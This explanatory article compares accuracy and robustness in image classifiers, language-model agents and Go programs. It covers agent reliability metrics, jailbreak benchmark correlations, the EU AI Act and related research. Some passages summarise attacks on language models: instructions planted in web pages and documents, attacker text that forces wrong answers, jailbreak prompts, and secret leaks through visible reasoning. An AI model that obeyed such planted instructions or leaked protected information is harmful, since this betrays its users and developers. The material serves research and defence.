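An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Researchers score it by the share of tasks it completes, because it doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes. They test its robustness by changing the conditions in ways that should leave the correct result the same. Pixel changes have no close equivalent in text, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

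| | Image classifier | Language-model agent | Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of images it gets right | Share of tasks it completes | Win rate against ordinary opponents |
| What changes | Pixel values | Wording of the request, tool faults, format of the tools' replies | The opponent's strategy |
| Robustness | Share of images it gets right under every allowed change | Success rate under changed conditions, often divided by the normal rate | Win rate against an opponent trained to beat it |

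The set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input is much harder to define for text than for images. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that adversarial training needs such a set, and that nobody can search through every way of wording a request. Developers therefore train language models against known attacks, while attackers look for new ones.

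Like image tests that add noise or blur, paraphrase tests usually report an average over the different wordings, not the worst case.

### Agents have gained more accuracy than reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which most people can answer but which need several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. They also used τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer requests for an airline and has to leave the booking database in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

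They ran each agent under four conditions.

1. *Repetition.* The agent attempted every task five times. Where a model has a setting for randomness, they set it to zero, but small rounding differences and varying server load can still make runs differ.
2. *Paraphrase.* GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce.
3. *Faults.* Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
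4. *Altered interfaces.* Field names and formats changed, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" might arrive as "2:00 PM" under a different label.

The robustness score for each of the last three conditions is a ratio, cut off at 1:

robustness = min( accuracy under the change / accuracy under normal conditions, 1 )

The first condition gives the outcome consistency. If p is the share of the five runs in which the agent completes a task, then

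consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it. Over five runs, a task contributes 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times or twice. Two agents that each complete 60% of their attempts can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent that completes each task in three of five runs scores 0.04.

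The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: robustness, consistency, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Consistency also covers how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues report safety violations separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents that could complete a task often failed on another attempt. Robustness to faults and altered interfaces was close to its maximum for most models. Sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely, with modest improvements in the latest models.

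The effect of paraphrasing also depended on the benchmark. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request on τ-bench leads to only a few possible actions, however the customer words it. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

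The near-perfect scores for faults may say more about the test than the agents. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would then see a failure in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls per task would complete about two-thirds of its tasks without meeting a single failure. The altered interfaces were mild as well, because the agent received tool descriptions that already contained the new names. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in use, and that they tested each benchmark with only one surrounding program for the agent.

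### Can a poor agent get a perfect score?

It can, for the same reason that a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect ratio of robust to clean accuracy. The three agents below are hypothetical.

| Agent | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with paraphrases | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 1.00 |

Agent A completes seven times as many paraphrased tasks as agent B but has the lower score. Agent C's accuracy rises by ten points when the tasks are paraphrased, but the cut-off at 1 hides this sensitivity to wording. The ratio also compares only averages. An agent that completed half of the tasks only in their original wording and the other half only when paraphrased would score 1, although the wording changed the result of every task. Reporting the accuracy under paraphrase next to the normal accuracy would avoid the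 first two problems, and comparing results task by task would avoid the third.

The consistency formula has a similar weakness. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1. As a model's chance of completing a task rises from 5% to 50%, its underlying consistency falls from 0.81 to 0, and returns to 0.81 only at 95%. A model can therefore become less consistent because it has started to complete tasks it used to fail every time. With only five runs, random variation also raises the score a little, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would average 0.2 rather than 0.

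Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The smaller models could also have scored well partly because they failed reliably. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, which the researchers say is probably due to low accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a related objection, that a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, and one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix and restrict than one that fails unpredictably. This is a good argument for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. It also suggests that the fairest comparison is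 between equally accurate agents, as with effective robustness for image models.

### Do more capable language models resist attacks better?

The agent study left out deliberate attacks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on robustness benchmarks, and on other tests that developers present as measures of safety, simply follow general capability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capability score. This score is the weighted sum that varies most across the models, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in their results. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the scores on each safety benchmark. For images, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score and tested 63 adversarially trained models.

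| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions about what a text implies, written to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with added typos, paraphrases and distractions | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of question, with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals | −0.31 |
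| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −0.43 |
| GCG | Jailbreak text found with gradients | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that standard classifiers find difficult | 0.98 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −0.42 |

ANLI, AdvGLUE and ImageNet-A therefore mostly measure capability. Their designers chose or altered the examples to make the models of the time fail, but for later models these examples are ordinary hard questions. The typos and paraphrases in AdvGLUE made little difference to the correlation, which was already 0.62 for the corresponding questions in GLUE, the benchmark it is based on. A higher score on such a test doesn't show that a new model is more robust than its general ability would predict.

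Scores on jailbreaks and PGD don't rise with capability, so they measure something else. The weakly negative correlations for jailbreaks are not strong evidence of a trade-off, because with 26 models, values of −0.28 and −0.31 could easily arise by chance, and the −0.43 for TAP is borderline. A model's resistance to jailbreaks also depends heavily on how much its developer trained it to refuse, which varies between developers for reasons unrelated to capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

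The PGD result comes from more models and better fits the trade-off seen in image classifiers. If the 63 models were trained against attacks of different strengths, the most protected ones would tend to have the lowest ImageNet accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues found in their experiments.

Ren and colleagues conclude that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers should work on properties that don't. They add that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test could also have one.

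### What can it cost to refuse harmful requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and researchers often measure robustness as the share of such requests that a model refuses. A model that refused every request would score 100% but be as useless as the classifier that always answers "frog". Evaluating a model therefore also requires, at least, the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses, which corresponds to clean error, and its performance on ordinary capability tests before and after the safety training.

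Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and after further training it refuses 95% and 10%. The model may have become better at telling the two kinds apart, or only more cautious. To find out, a developer could change the original model's instructions or the threshold of a filter until it also refuses 95% of harmful requests. If it then refuses 20% of harmless ones, the training made the model better at telling them apart. If it refuses 10%, the training only moved the model along the same trade-off curve, as a larger weight does in TRADES.

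Some wrongful refusals are probably unavoidable. Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer breaks a developer's rules, for instance when it is unclear whether a reply gives general information or enough detail to help someone do harm. An honest user and a malicious one can also send the same words. A model that has only the text must treat them alike, so it either refuses the honest user or helps the malicious one. This is the same overlap between classes that forces a trade-off in the mathematical examples, and here it occurs in real data. More capability can reduce errors on clear cases, but only information from outside the text, such as the user's verified profession, could separate identical requests.

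### Does more time to reason help without a loss?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more or fewer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning protects two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks. In one group of tests, the model solved arithmetic problems while an attacker used a passage of text to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it answered questions from a web page that contained planted instructions. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

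Longer reasoning made most of these attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In a few settings the success rate rose at first, possibly because a model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. The benefit was clear only when the rules were unambiguous. Attackers could often word harmful requests so that answering wasn't clearly a violation, and longer reasoning didn't stop those attacks.

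Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same with 12 smaller open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. If a model reached the limit, they cut off its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table shows typical results as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

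| Test | Model | Robustness at 100 tokens | Robustness at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeping a secret from the developer's instructions | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The improvement on planted instructions depended on the prompt, which told the model to ignore any instructions in the document. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply that rule.

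Zaremba and colleagues write that most defences tend to lower performance on ordinary inputs, whereas longer reasoning improves it "across the board", citing earlier OpenAI results. But longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this on some tasks built to find such failures, although accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning also takes more time and computation for every answer, even though the great majority of inputs are not attacks.

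Another cost appears if an attacker can read the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer, more of it made every kind of test worse. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Their explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance q of revealing something it shouldn't, then the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

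1 − (1 − q)^L

If each token has a chance q = 1/10,000 of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The chance per token probably varies in practice, but a longer text gives more opportunities for a leak.

How much this matters depends on the attack. A password in the visible reasoning is a leak even if the final answer omits it, but a planted instruction there may do no harm, since the model could be repeating it to reject it. Hiding the reasoning removes part of the problem, but some models call tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect before there is a final answer to check.

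Reasoning time seems to add to other defences more than it replaces them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation when answering helps most if a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training (training on attacked data). It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its rules to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. If so, a developer who skips adversarial training because the model can reason would gain little from the reasoning.

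### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

Go is a favourable case for robustness. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can make only legal moves. A perfect strategy would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so Go has no unavoidable trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their constructed problem.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo rates the ring as safe until the attacker captures it. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

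Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions that the attack produces, which KataGo's developer had already begun doing. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

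They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the program uses to explore possible continuations before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps. The compute column compares the attacker's total training compute with that of the program it attacks.

| Program under attack | Search | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
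|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | Original ring attack | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, practice positions | 512 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo December 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | New ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more practice positions | 4,096 | New ring attack | 9% | 75% |
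| KataGo May 2024, more practice positions | 65,536 | New ring attack | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 4,096 | Attacker from the last round | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | New ring attack | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks that the program had trained against. When KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks, one attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that won most of its games with a slightly different ring. Human players can hardly tell these variants apart and defend against all of them in the same way. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general rule, much as an image network trained on a one-step attack has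 no resistance to PGD.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new ring attack won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. More search generally helps, as more reasoning does for language models. But against the strongest attackers, a defended program needed a larger increase in search to recover than it would need to overtake an ordinary copy of itself.

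Nine rounds of training also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both versions searched 4,096 steps, the undefended 2022 version beat the hardened one in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo scale used to rate players. About 18% of the hardened version's training games were against an attacker. Tseng and colleagues were more willing than KataGo's developer to give up some ordinary strength, but they chose this share after early experiments suggested that the program could learn to resist the attack without becoming weaker overall.

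The loss may not come entirely from the defence, because Tseng and colleagues simplified the work by switching off several features of KataGo's usual training, such as handicap games, and this could also have weakened the program. KataGo's own developer used far fewer practice positions, in only a few tenths of a percent of games, and the program continued to get stronger between December 2023 and May 2024. But at high levels of search, the developer's version remained easier to beat than the nine-round program. At 65,536 steps, the best attackers won 56% of games against the May 2024 version and 42% against the nine-round one.

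## When should robustness outweigh accuracy in choosing a system?

A robust model is the better choice when the errors it prevents under attack would do more harm than the errors it adds on ordinary inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, this happens for the best CIFAR-10 models once attackers alter about 7% of the inputs. The figure falls below 1% if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. European law requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and robust but sets no minimum for either, so developers have to make this choice and justify it.

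### The break-even attack rate

Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs that a system receives. Let G be the robust model's gain under attack, meaning its robust accuracy minus the standard model's, and let L be its loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The robust model gets more inputs right overall when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

The two models are equally good when

q = L / (L + G)

On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which are the scores Bunzel uses in VanillaBench. The best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Its robust accuracy is assumed here to be 0%, as Tsipras and colleagues measured for their standard network at the same limit. The robust model therefore loses 5.9 points of clean accuracy (L) and gains 75.28 points of robust accuracy (G), so the break-even share is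 5.9/81.18, or about 7.3%. If attackers alter 1% of the inputs, the standard model gets 98.5% right and the robust one gets 93.4%. If they alter 20%, the standard model gets 79.6% right and the robust one gets 89.9%.

Errors under attack often cost more, because an attacker picks the errors that are worth causing. If each one costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes

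q = L / (L + k × G)

With k = 10, it falls to about 0.8%. The table applies both formulas to a leading robust model on each RobustBench track, again assuming the best standard model gets nothing right under attack.

| Track | L (points) | G (points) | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel-wise 8/255 | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
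| CIFAR-100, pixel-wise 8/255 | 20.9 | 42.7 | 33% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, pixel-wise 4/255 | 12.4 | 59.7 | 17% | 2.0% |

The break-even share is sensitive to the choice of standard model. A company that could only run a WideResNet-28-10, with 96.0% clean accuracy, would break even at 3.1% on the first track. Small errors in the robustness figure matter much less. The adapted attack that later reduced this figure from 75.28% to 73.10% raises the break-even share only from 7.3% to 7.5%.

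Combining a standard and a robust network can be better than choosing one of them. One such combination, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is more accurate overall than either of its component networks when attackers alter between about 4.5% and 59% of the inputs. Below that range the standard network is more accurate, and above it the robust network is. Within the range, the combination is the best choice if the extra computation is acceptable.

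### Who decides what an error costs?

The formula treats k as known, but choosing it is a value judgement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of choice using the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated. A developer can multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects its relative importance. But this assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

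Total accuracy also does not show which errors a model makes. One melanoma app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that software that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well on the general population. In such cases, L and G should be calculated separately for missed cancers and false alarms, because a robust model that loses two points of accuracy by missing cancers is very different from one that loses them through extra false alarms.

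### What the formula leaves out

The attack rate may depend on which model the developer chooses, because a system that fails under every attack attracts attackers and a more robust one may discourage them. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the robust model deterred every attack, it would be the better choice once the standard model faced an attack rate of 5.9%, compared with 7.3% without deterrence. The difference is small because most of the robust model's errors are on clean inputs.

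Attackers who keep trying matter more. A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that an attack succeeds on about a quarter of images. Someone who needs just one altered picture to get past a filter can try several. With five randomly chosen pictures, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7528⁵ ≈ 76%

and with ten it is about 94%. The robust model then offers much less protection than its score suggests, unless the system limits the number of attempts. Attackers can also make changes outside the threat model, for which neither model's robust accuracy is evidence.

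Developers rarely know q, the share of images that attackers have altered. Altered images can look normal, so records of past attacks may miss many of them, and a new system has no records. Developers can more easily judge whether q is likely to be above or below the break-even share. If plausible estimates of q run from 2% to 10%, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice when the break-even share is 0.8%, but it does when the break-even share is 7.3%, because q could then be on either side of it.

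The average number of errors also doesn't show whether many of them occur at once. Suppose a company processes 1,000 images a day, and on one day in a hundred an attacker alters all of them. The attack rate is 1%, well below the break-even rate of 7.3%, and the standard model makes fewer errors on average, about 15 a day against 66. But it makes 5 errors on a normal day and 1,000 on the day of the attack, while the robust model makes 64 and about 247. If staff can find and correct up to 300 errors a day, they can correct all of the robust model's errors, but on the day of the attack they would leave 700 of the standard model's uncorrected. A company that can handle a moderate number of errors every day but not a large number at once therefore has good reason to choose the robust model even when the attack rate is below break-even.

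Finally, a developer may be able to keep attackers away from the inputs. A camera inside a locked factory is much harder to attack than a website where anyone can upload a picture. If access controls cut the attack rate from 10% to 1%, the standard model becomes the better choice in the CIFAR-10 example, and the company keeps the 5.9 points of clean accuracy. Hiding the model's weights weakens each attack instead of making attacks rarer. If the standard model then got 60% of attacked images right and the robust one 90%, G would fall to 30 points and the break-even share would rise to about 16%. Access controls don't prevent fog, worn lenses or new kinds of patient, so a system still needs testing against unintentional changes.

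### Average case, worst case or something in between

A worst-case measure such as robust accuracy is appropriate when an attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail, but it is a very strict standard for random noise. An average over random changes can be too lenient, because it can be high even when the model often fails on some images.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a criterion between the two. An image counts as right if the model is correct under at least a share 1 − ρ of random allowed changes:

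P[ f(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here δ is drawn at random from the allowed changes, and ρ is the tolerance. With ρ = 0.01, the model may fail on up to 1% of the changes to an image. If the model is correct under 99.5% of them, the image adds 0.995 to average accuracy, 1 to the new measure and 0 to robust accuracy. If it is correct under 90% of them, the image adds 0.9 to average accuracy and 0 to the other two measures.

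To train for this criterion, Robey and colleagues make many random changes to each image, find the share ρ with the highest losses, and adjust the weights to reduce those losses. This takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel. DALE is the adversarial training method that did best under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over random changes | Right under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
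|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 84.69% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training lowers clean accuracy by about half a point but beats every other method under random changes to the input. Robey and colleagues put its lead at more than six points for ρ = 0.01, although their results show 5.65 points over DALE. Like standard training, it offers no defence against adversarial attacks.

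They also proved that, under their criterion, the trade-off almost disappears as d grows in one simple problem, where two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The gap between the best probabilistic robustness a linear classifier can reach and the best clean accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but it doesn't shrink in the worst case, where ρ = 0.

A random change in a high-dimensional space hardly ever points in the direction that harms the classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, and a Euclidean limit of 0.5, an attacker can push a point the full 0.5 towards the decision boundary. But 99% of random changes within the limit push it less than about 0.021 in that direction, so ignoring the worst 1% makes the threat about 24 times smaller. The trade-off disappears largely because the criterion leaves out the changes that cause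 it. When Robey and colleagues trained with a lower ρ, the share of changes the criterion ignores, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, as in ordinary adversarial training.

The choice of criterion should therefore depend on where the changes come from. For sensor noise, probabilistic training looks worthwhile. Compared with the standard network, it loses 0.56 points on clean images and gains 2.46 on randomly changed ones, so it is better on average once more than about 19% of the images are noisy. If people might attack the system, a high score under random changes is almost no evidence of how well it will perform.

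### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires every high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an appropriate level, and to stay that way over its whole lifecycle. The Act doesn't use a break-even rule. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices.

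The Act uses these words differently from machine-learning researchers. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggest remedies such as backups and fail-safe plans. It treats adversarial examples and tampering with training data as cybersecurity problems. High robust accuracy is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity under the Act, and a developer needs other tests to show robustness.

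"Accuracy" is also broader than the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission's request for technical standards defines it as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The appropriate level depends on the system's role. They suggest that melanoma software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might need less accuracy.

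Article 15 of the EU AI Act has no rule for cases where improving one quality reduces another. For these cases, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites Article 9(4), on risk management, which provides for an "appropriate balance" between measures that meet the Act's different requirements. This allows a trade-off but doesn't specify how much accuracy a developer may give up. The Act also requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, and it lists preventing and detecting attacks among them. A developer who keeps attackers away from the inputs therefore seems to have a reasonable case for using a more accurate, less robust model.

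*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) criticises the Act for assuming that a developer can change a system to meet one metric without harming its overall performance. Adversarial training is a clear counterexample. Research offers developers little help with this problem. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers that measured robustness, fairness or another property alongside performance on the main task. Of these, 59 gave no advice on using the additional measurement during development, and only one made a concrete recommendation for improving the system as a whole.

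### The standards and the new deadlines

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Following a "harmonised" standard is voluntary, but a developer who does so is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let developers decide which error rates and trade-offs are acceptable.

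Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Vagueness* that existing robustness standards were too general. The one international robustness standard that Europe had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A second part, on mathematical proofs of robustness, had not become a European standard, and a third, on attacks and distribution shift, was only planned. The researchers want general standards to link to specific ones for each field, supported by a shared collection of tests that developers can add to.

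An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives developers more time to comply. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A hiring tool would have to comply in 2027, and melanoma software that counts as a medical device in 2028. Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

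### What should developers disclose?

Article 15 requires developers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act's documentation rules also require them to justify those metrics and report accuracy for the groups of people the system is meant for. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns such duties into a checklist for hiring tools based on language models. The checklist covers whether the customer can understand the accuracy figures, which technical measures maintain accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and how the system's limitations affect all three.

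Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting metrics separately, because a combined score hides how much weight each one received. The simple average of clean and robust accuracy, for example, is the accuracy a system would have if attackers altered half of its inputs. On CIFAR-10, the robust model has the higher average, 84.4% to 49.8%, although the standard model is more accurate at any attack rate below 7.3%. With separate figures, a buyer can apply the attack rate and error cost that fit their own situation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also want developers to document how they chose the test data, how uncertain the results are, and why they consider the performance acceptable.

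A robustness figure needs a description of the test. Like Freiesleben and Grote, Tamponi and colleagues want developers to specify what must stay stable and under which changes. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of attack. The other took a tuberculosis model trained on X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups measured how well their model separated healthy from diseased cases before and after the change, but a good result in one test would be little evidence of a good result in the other.

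Owotogbe and colleagues give the most detailed list, with 44 requirements for robustness audits. An audit should define the claim it tests, the parts of the system it covers, the types of disturbance, and any exclusions, with reasons. It should also record how the robustness claim might conflict with accuracy, fairness, privacy or cost, and how assumptions about those conflicts affected the measurements and decisions. The final report should include the evidence, limitations and remaining risks. If the system depends on another company's model, auditors should also report how limited access to that model restricts their conclusions.

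Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 of the requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were positive, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support. Only about 8% of the people invited responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in auditing. The survey measured only whether practitioners considered the requirements relevant and workable. The team has not yet tested them in real audits.

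## Is accuracy valued only as a means to robustness?

Test accuracy and robustness are both mostly means to the same end, which is correct answers in use. In addition to a high rate of correct answers, some philosophers and AI safety researchers want answers that could not easily have been wrong, or some assurance that a system will never fail disastrously.

The question combines two claims. The first is empirical, that raising test accuracy tends to make a model more robust. This holds for many natural distribution shifts, where accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the shifted data, but not for adversarial attacks. The second is about value, that test accuracy is worth having only for the sake of dependable performance in use. Neither claim implies the other. People can value a medicine only for the sake of health even if it doesn't work, and music can be worth hearing for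 its own sake even if it also lowers blood pressure. But if test accuracy is only a means, a high score is worth little wherever it doesn't lead to dependable performance in use.

### Why test accuracy looks like a means

One argument for the value claim is that nobody needs a model's answers on its test set, because developers must already have the correct answers to score them. For example, a hospital that tests a model on 1,000 past patients already has their diagnoses in its records. It runs the test to find out how well the model will diagnose future patients.

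As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a test score is good evidence about future cases if the developers chose the model without using the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how misleading the score can be. For n test cases,

P[ |test accuracy − true accuracy| > t ] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

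With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the score is off by more than two percentage points is below 0.1%.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) compares benchmarks to psychological tests. An employer who gives applicants an intelligence test wants to learn about their abilities, not whether they can complete number sequences. Researchers likewise treat ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score by itself supports, at most, a conclusion about expected error on new cases from the same population. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, such as that the benchmark's images resemble those the system will be used on. Researchers should state these assumptions and look for evidence for and against them.

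Freiesleben and Grote come close to claiming that accuracy is valued only as a means to robustness. They call performance in deployment the most crucial target of robustness, because prediction is the main purpose of this kind of machine learning. They say that low error on data like the training data is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They don't say that such accuracy has no other value, and no one seems to have defended that stronger claim in print.

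### Correct answers, not stability, are the goal

The hospital argument shows that test accuracy is a means to giving correct answers in use. It shows that test accuracy is a means to robustness only if "robustness" includes correctness as well as stability. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but usually useless.

Accuracy can also matter when robustness doesn't. Suppose a museum wants to label a million scanned photographs. The collection is complete, nobody will alter it, and staff have labelled a random sample by hand. If one model gets 95% of the sample right and a more robust model gets 90%, choosing the more robust model adds about 50,000 wrong labels and gains nothing.

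A model may be inadequate even if its answers are usually correct and stable. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A model that always answers "healthy" would have a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 98%, but it would never detect the disease.

A different problem arises when scientists use a model as a measuring instrument. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers that rely on trained models. Both pass the usual tests of accuracy, but they disagree in a way that depends on the temperature. Suppose one reads half a degree too high in winter and half a degree too low in summer, and the other does the reverse. Neither is ever wrong by more than half a degree, but their measurements of the difference between summer and winter are two degrees apart. A robustness test checks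 whether one model's output changes when the input or the conditions do. Žliobaitė wants scientists also to check whether different models, trained for the same purpose by the same procedure, give the same measurement.

### The reliabilist view

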